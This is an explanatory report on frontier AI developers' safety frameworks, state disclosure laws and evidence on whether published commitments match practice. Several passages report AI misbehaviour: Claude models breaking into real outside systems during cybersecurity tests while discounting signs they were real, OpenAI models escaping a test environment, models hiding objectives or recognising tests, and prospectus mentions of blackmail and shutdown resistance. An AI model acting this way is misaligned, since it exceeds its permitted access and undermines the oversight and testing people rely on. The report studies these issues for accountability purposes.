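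- a safety framework covering ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators, security, and risks from models that the company uses internally;
- any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
- a model report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising the company's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

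A smaller frontier developer does not have to publish a framework, and its model report needs only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

A company's framework only has to cover "catastrophic risks", meaning risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

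Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymised incident totals.

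SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

This is aimed at untrue claims, the kind of box-ticking that researchers found among Italian companies only by comparing their declarations with their procedures. It probably does much less about boilerplate, such as a developer's statement that it "takes a rigorous approach to safety", which contains very little information but would be hard to prove false.

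Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. One violation would therefore cost at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty, but a company could be penalized for several. The penalty also applies if a large developer breaks its own framework. The law forbids smaller frontier developers from making false statements too, but it sets no civil penalty if they do, because the penalty clause does not mention them.

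### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. METR notes that the act requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, to report a critical safety incident.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on what it finds. The auditor will check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and published its model reports, but does not have to judge whether the models are safe. A developer that fully follows a weak framework could therefore pass.

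Under laws signed in September 2026, California will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029, but developers do not have to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Congress could still change what developers must disclose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft bill that would create federal transparency duties and, for three years, restrict state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

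### What developers decide for themselves

Under SB 53, a developer reports mostly against a framework it wrote itself, whereas a British company reports against a code written by somebody else. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover and requires the developer to describe "how" it approaches each, but it does not specify what level of capability is too dangerous or which safeguards are enough. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trusting the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say.

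Suppose one developer promises in its framework to give outside testers four weeks with every new model, and another writes that it "may consult external experts where appropriate". Both have described their approach, but if the first gives testers only two weeks, it has broken its framework and could face a penalty. The second can give them no time at all, as long as it doesn't claim otherwise. The attorney general might argue that such a vague framework doesn't meet the law's requirements, but the law sets no clear standard of detail.

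The first developer could also rewrite its promise. It would have to publish the new version and a justification, but it could do so up to 30 days after the change, and SB 53 does not say what counts as an adequate justification. In effect, this is "comply or explain" applied to the company's own earlier policy.

Outside testing is also voluntary. Legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to use third-party evaluators but later removed the requirement, according to CSIS, and RAISE lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Developers now only have to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, and they may disclose that they used none. CSIS concludes more generally that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice.

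Developers also decide what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Developers have to publish a model report only when they deploy a model to outsiders, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own use does not have to publish one.

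Some of this freedom may not last. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California had published recommendations on 18 November for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

### Which models pass 10^26 operations?

Even the compulsory parts of the American state laws apply only above a threshold that many leading models do not reach. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported the statement.

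Anthropic itself is probably still subject to SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold, and "most" implies that some Claude models exceeded it. But the model reports and framework that the law requires have to cover only frontier models. If Kaplan's figures count computing as the law does, Anthropic had no duty under SB 53 to publish model reports for most of its 2026 releases, and any it did publish for those models were voluntary. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also refers to frontier models, so it is doubtful that it covers statements about other models, unless they concern compliance with the framework.

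The law counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training in which a model learns from rewards). If Kaplan left any of that out, more Claude models would be over the threshold. When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, the law does not clearly count the large model's computing. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced this with California's wording.

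Carnegie Endowment (2025) had anticipated the problem, warning that more efficient training could produce riskier models below the threshold. Few models exceeded the threshold at the time, though Carnegie expected other major labs to cross it soon. Maldonado adds that the threshold could catch too many models, citing a projection by the research group Epoch AI of more than 200 notable models above it by 2030. Both could happen, since a large but inefficiently trained model can be less capable than a smaller one.

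Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the AI Act but not SB 53. The European threshold is also more flexible, because a developer can seek an exemption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the AI Office can decide to cover a model below the threshold.

Readers of a Californian model report cannot easily tell whether the developer had to publish it, because the law does not require developers to disclose the amount of computing used. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Its recommendations go to the Legislature, which would have to change the law, whereas the European Commission can amend its own threshold.

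## Do AI developers' safety disclosures match what they do?

The evidence only partly answers this question, because researchers have mostly graded what developers write. Those documents are as indirect a guide to conduct as the Italian companies' written procedures were. The researchers found vague commitments, patchy evidence that companies kept their promises, and many policy changes that the companies did not clearly announce. The closest checks on practice concern one company, Anthropic. In autumn 2026, outside evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found that its case fell far short of ruling out misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They also concluded that Anthropic had understated how much its AI research was speeding up.

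### What the frameworks commit developers to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the text of 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. It adapted the criteria from risk management in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each developer from 0% to 100% on each one. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

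Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because other industries took decades to reach the standard, which the researchers call aspirational. It is fairer to compare developers with what they have already written. A framework that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

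Developers scored poorly on several points that would let an outsider hold them to account. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most kept discretion over important decisions such as pausing development. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

One criterion resembles "comply or explain", because developers earn marks for justifying why they left a recognised risk out of their framework. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% on it. Cohere did give a reason for leaving out radiological and nuclear risks and risks from autonomous AI, arguing that research on how likely they are is still immature. Its explanation is like those of the British companies that objected to a provision itself. Readers may well disagree with Cohere, but they can assess its reasoning.

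The study measures only text. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework, which came third. They give one example of a company that did not follow its own framework. In 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although it had committed in its framework to share its test results. An earlier draft of that framework had contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and the final version, published the month after the model's release, no longer contained them.

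### What developers publish about their models

Stanford's latest index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), looks at a much wider range of disclosures, and safety is only part of it. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build, test and release their models, and what happens when people use them.

The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. The researchers suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid the lowest scores but have little reason to aim for the highest.

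Companies tended to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and other risks, but often with too little detail about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen. Readers of such model reports get a conclusion but have to trust the company for most of the reasoning, like readers of a British annual report in which the board "has determined" that its chair is effective.

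The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, notes that this was the first edition to update the original indicators. The index also covered some companies for the first time, including xAI. There are still signs of a real decline, because some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

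Companies that prepared their own submissions scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into taking part. Anthropic was one of six companies whose information the researchers had to collect themselves. Because the index counts disclosures, a high score is not evidence that the disclosures are accurate.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 technology companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions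 and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

Companies met 53% of the indicators on average, with scores ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one fits the individual scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators and the other two must have met one each, which makes eight out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

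The companies also scored poorly on encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They averaged 34%, and eight scored zero. This is surprising because a reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images so that people can tell where they came from. Half the companies made no models of this kind and mostly got the marks automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

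A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reason to keep some security details secret. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. And the scores don't show whether the promises changed what the companies did.

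Eight companies appear both here and in the grading of safety frameworks:

| Company | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The companies rank in a similar order in both columns, but every company does far better in the right-hand one. The researchers compared a policy with nuclear industry practices in one case, and in the other looked for any reasonable step towards a loosely worded promise. The similar order may mean that the same companies take safety more seriously, or only that they publish more.

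### Changes that developers did not announce

Developers can also stay in compliance with a safety framework by changing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and tracked 710 commitments through 12 revisions.

Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequences, who had to act, or how much the developer would disclose. Zhu then considered whether someone reading only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. If the developer mentioned the general subject without the direction or substance of the change, Zhu counted the change as partly announced.

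Developers published an account of eight of these revisions:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
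| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| **Total** | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** |

Developers clearly announced 36% of the changes, partly announced 34% and did not mention 30%. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which made 88 material changes and published no account of any of them.

The result depends on how finely one divides a framework. Developers had not clearly announced 64% of changes when Zhu counted individual commitments, but 49% when Zhu counted changed sections.

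Google DeepMind, for example, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company once illustrated a substantial acceleration as doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. In the next version it dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models, but later made that access discretionary. None of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change.

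Developers changed 306 existing commitments, and weakened, removed or moved to another document 230 of them (75%). That share overstates the overall weakening because it leaves out the 173 commitments they added. With those included, slightly under half of all changes were weakenings. Developers failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and this rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions.

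Anthropic has done the most to make its changes visible. For five of its seven revisions it published a marked-up copy showing every edit, so Zhu left those five out of the totals. But it published no such copy for its largest revision, version 3.0, in February 2026. It explained at length why it was loosening promises that had applied regardless of what competitors did, but did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic could change it at any time.

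There is no sign that California's requirement that developers justify changes has helped. Developers failed to clearly announce 60% of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to rule out an effect.

Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's own model, for the first round of coding and the checks on it, and personally settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. In a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, but nearly always agreed about which changes the developer had not mentioned at all. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure.

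Anyone with both versions can find an unannounced change by comparing them, but a reader who trusts the company's summary will miss a good deal. Other reviewers have noticed the weakening too. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, gave no company more than a C+ in its AI Safety Index. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the index's evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts".

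### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The clearest public allegation of a broken promise concerns a framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet California's law. OpenAI wrote that it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control (a model escaping human oversight). It would give the model a tier from one to three for each.

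In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and published the results. It called that policy the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. OpenAI seems to regard the tiers as a restatement of work it was already doing.

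This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest risk rating, "critical". It is weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk, according to the Midas Project. Stelling and colleagues did credit OpenAI with tracking several related dangers in the framework, such as models that copy themselves or hide their abilities, so OpenAI could argue that the framework partly covers loss of control. But OpenAI can track a danger without publishing a tier for it with each model.

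It is easy to verify that the tiers are missing, because the framework and the model reports are public. It is harder to determine whether the omission breaks the law. The omission also doesn't show that OpenAI neglected the risk, since it may have assessed its models for loss of control without publishing the result. That would be a failure of disclosure rather than of safety. But if the Midas Project is right, OpenAI departed from its own policy three times in about four months without acknowledging it.

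### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Only people with access to a company can compare its disclosures with its practice. Anthropic has given METR more of this access than any other developer is known to have allowed. The arrangement began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which describes the risk from misaligned models as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

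The later reviews were more than a formality. In March 2026 METR (2026) examined an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic revised the report during the review. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that this model and less capable ones posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Even after seeing extra non-public material, METR wrote in an updated edition of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR again expected Anthropic to change the public version.

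In August Anthropic published a new risk report, covering models up to 15 July. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed its argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

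Anthropic's conclusion may therefore be right even though its argument is weak. That is a problem for later models, because the argument relies partly on models' low capability, which will not last. Anthropic acknowledged some of the uncertainty in its *Risk Report* (2026), which listed among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believed and might recognise tests more often than it thought.

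The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The published text could be accurate in every sentence and still leave readers with too favourable an impression.

The three reviewers called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, so they tested Anthropic's reasoning but mostly had to accept its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments and did not alter their conclusions.

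### How fast was Anthropic's research accelerating?

METR had much better access for its next review. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development more closely, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold.

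METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, and its best guess of the share was about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

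METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in August. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

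The disagreement does not show that Anthropic misled anyone. METR's estimate drew partly on two models that Anthropic finished training after 15 July, so the company had less evidence when it made its assessment. The estimate is also uncertain. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's staff disagreed on some points. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster.

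Readers cannot settle the question themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

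McCandlish's safety argument is plausible, though it also suits the company. METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings. METR takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The public still has to rely on METR's judgement about the redactions, but that is better than relying on Anthropic's alone.

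Much less is known about practice at other companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during those months. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes, rather than checking each company's published claims. All four companies chose to take part, and a developer with more to hide would presumably be less willing to.

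### Disclosures that hurt the company

Some disclosures are hard to explain as box-ticking, because they are specific and make the company look bad. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revealed that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Because of the gap, the company judged the risk from chemical and biological weapons to be worse than it had previously assessed.

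The report also has sections on Anthropic's own mistakes, which the blogger thezvi lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one case the company directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. In another, AI agents had access to sensitive resources with no monitoring or restrictions. Outsiders would probably never have discovered either. A company that only wanted to satisfy California's law could have written something much shorter and blander.

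Anthropic was also fairly open about Claude models breaking into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, disclosing four cases in the summer of 2026. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted signs that the systems were real.

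The company had described the incidents more favourably in a letter to Congress, writing that they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It later retreated from this. The two accounts agree on what happened but differ on what it meant, and companies have the most room to flatter themselves when interpreting events.

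Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes a post in which Anthropic said it had responded to the incidents by making its test environments more secure and temporarily stopping many tests that gave models internet access. The company also conceded that a claim about safety is only as sound as the test behind it.

Anthropic's critics are not persuaded that its candour in some places makes up for weak commitments in others. One of them, Nathan Calvin, complained that the company had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding commitments on how it uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing decisions that had involved some sacrifice for the company, including supporting California's law and delaying its Mythos model. thezvi agreed that these were sacrifices, but thought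 other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

OpenAI has made damaging disclosures too. In July 2026 it revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet, as Forlini reports. It also published an unflattering "critical" rating for its new product, Astra.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned soon after the Astra release. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not nearly careful enough, and that the problem lay in their culture, deeper than particular rules or laws. This is one former employee's view, and he was criticizing the companies' conduct more than the accuracy of their reports. But Robinson knew well what went into OpenAI's reports, and he evidently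 did not think that writing them had made the company careful.

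## Would the same patterns arise among a few fast-moving AI developers?

Some of the same patterns would probably arise. Frontier AI developers' documents get more readers than those of most listed companies, so false claims about plain facts should be rarer. But the developers write their own safety frameworks, release models faster than outsiders can review them, and make safety claims that nobody yet knows how to verify. Vague promises and quiet rewriting should therefore be more common than in corporate governance.

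This is an argument from analogy, since nobody has compared the two settings directly, and some parts of it are much firmer than others:

| Feature of the AI setting | Likely effect, compared with listed companies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Contradictions are easier to catch, but documents are easier to copy | Moderate |
| Resources | Less box-ticking at the largest developers, more at late entrants | Low |
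| Speed | More reused text and out-of-date claims | Moderate |
| Authorship | Fewer declared departures, more rewriting | High |
| Checkability | More claims that nobody can refute | High |
| Audience | Closer reading, but little power to punish | Fairly low |

### A dozen documents instead of thousands

Investors struggle to read every annual report in the FTSE 350. By December 2025 only twelve AI companies had published safety policies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), so one determined reader can read them all, as Zhu did. Companies should be discouraged from making untrue claims that are so easy to detect, at least about matters that are public.

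Having few firms also makes imitation easier, because a new developer needs to read only a handful of frameworks to learn what a respectable one looks like. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an Oxford analysis that found frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure, though they often differ in terminology and detail. This is weak evidence of copying, because California's law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, which would push developers towards the same headings anyway. A common structure also helps readers compare frameworks.

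Developers can also tie their standards to each other's. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. If one developer loosens its safeguards, another can do the same without breaking its own framework. By contrast, a British company whose board falls short of the code has still departed from it, even if it can point to a rival with a weak board.

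Researchers will have to rely on case studies, because statistics will not settle how common box-ticking is among so few firms. If six of twelve developers ticked boxes, four of them in the smaller half and two in the larger half, box-ticking would be twice as common among the smaller developers. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, more than half the time.

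### Rich firms and late ones

American companies that adopted incentive plans late made fewer awards under them, and there is weaker evidence that small companies tick boxes more than large ones. If the same holds in AI, the newest and smallest developers are the most likely to tick boxes. They may also find it harder to prove they are sincere. Homewood and colleagues note that some costs of an outside review are the same however narrow the review is, so smaller developers may be unable to afford one.

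But money alone doesn't seem to produce a good framework. Microsoft and Amazon have long-established corporate governance functions, yet Stelling and colleagues gave them only 25% and 21% on governance, compared with 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. One explanation they suggest is that companies with less capable models face less outside pressure to show how they manage risk. If so, outside pressure matters more than wealth, which would fit the Italian finding that companies had better procedures when institutional investors attended meetings.

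A developer with revenue of $600 million counts as small in this industry, but it is far bigger than most companies on AIM and can certainly hire someone to write a proper report. xAI had plenty of money when it released Grok 4 without one. A shortage of staff is therefore a less convincing reason for box-ticking here. Entering late may matter more, because a late entrant can adopt a framework to look respectable without having faced the problems that led others to write theirs.

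### Four models in seven weeks

Governance codes are designed for one statement a year about a board that changes slowly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth release in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, outside evaluators who took the twenty business days that the EU's code recommends would have to test two or more models at once.

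As releases speed up, developers will presumably make more use of the code's exemption for models they consider as safe as earlier ones. Their staff will also have less time to write each report, and the corporate evidence suggests that they will use standard text instead. Reusing text may be honest when two models are close variants, but a reader can't easily tell from an unchanged paragraph whether the developer repeated the test or copied the earlier result.

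Even careful statements will go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change.

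An annual review also has more changes to cover if Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, as METR estimated. Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

One advantage of speed is that a developer that publishes a report every few weeks gives outsiders many chances to compare its statements. The developer can also correct a poor report sooner than a company that reports once a year.

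### Rewriting instead of explaining

A British company that stops following a provision of the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare a departure or make a false claim, because it can't change the Code. An AI developer can also rewrite the safety commitment it no longer follows. This option hardly exists in corporate governance, but AI developers have already used it often enough to provide direct evidence, so there is little need to rely on an analogy with corporate codes.

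The practice is also not new. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, then dropped the promise in a later revision of its policy. Anthropic replied that it had discussed the change in a marked-up copy on its website and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level.

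Developers do need to revise their frameworks. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give three reasons for flexibility in *From Principles to Rules*: the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve them. They warn that specific rules can quickly become outdated and can encourage box-ticking. A developer that had to keep every promise it made in 2023 would probably now be running some pointless tests.

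But Schuett and colleagues, who assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, recommend broad principles only if regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them. Without that oversight, a developer can choose both how to follow its principles and how much they require.

### Claims that no test can confirm

Anyone can count the independent directors on a board, but the count doesn't show how independently they think. Similarly, some of AI developers' promises are easier to check than others. A reviewer with access to the company can establish whether outside testers had four weeks with a model, but it is much harder to establish that the model is safe.

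Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testers can show a model has a dangerous capability by getting it to use that capability, but can't show in the same way that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing will produce the same results as a model that never had one, however many tests of the same kind are run.

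Even without deception, tests support only limited claims. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests out of 1,000, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time under the same conditions. If people give it a million similar tasks a day, up to about 3,000 daily failures would be consistent with that record. Conditions in real use may also differ from those in the tests, since models can often recognise a test.

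Researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which linear probes, simple classifiers trained on this activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But at those rates, if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Independent evaluators also rarely have the access to a model's internals that probes require.

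Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on a particular capability. Their argument is about the most serious claims, which matter most for a safety framework. They do not accuse developers of fraud, but a developer can make one of these claims sincerely without knowing whether it is true. This is rare in corporate governance, because a board can usually find out whether it follows a provision.

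### Who reads the disclosures, and who can act on them

Shareholders were the intended readers of governance statements because a badly run company loses their money. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on other people. Shareholders in AI companies therefore have less reason to press for substantive disclosure than shareholders in Morrison or Marks & Spencer had, and even they mostly waited until results were bad to do so.

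Anthropic's listing in November 2026 added public shareholders to the readers of its disclosures but gave them little power. The founders collectively hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so new shareholders can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders on those matters. This protects the company from investors who want it to spend less on safety and from those who want it to spend more.

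Anthropic's prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It was unusually frank for a document written for investors, mentioning catastrophic risks to humanity, blackmail by models and resistance to being shut down. But a company preparing to sell shares has a legal motive to list everything that might go wrong. In addition, thezvi found much of the document repetitive and complained that it played down the danger.

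Regulators are more promising readers of safety disclosures. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) concluded that, under the voluntary commitments, developers did not have to justify their safety decisions to anyone. The European Commission's new powers change that for models on the European market, though it is still unclear how often the Commission will use them.

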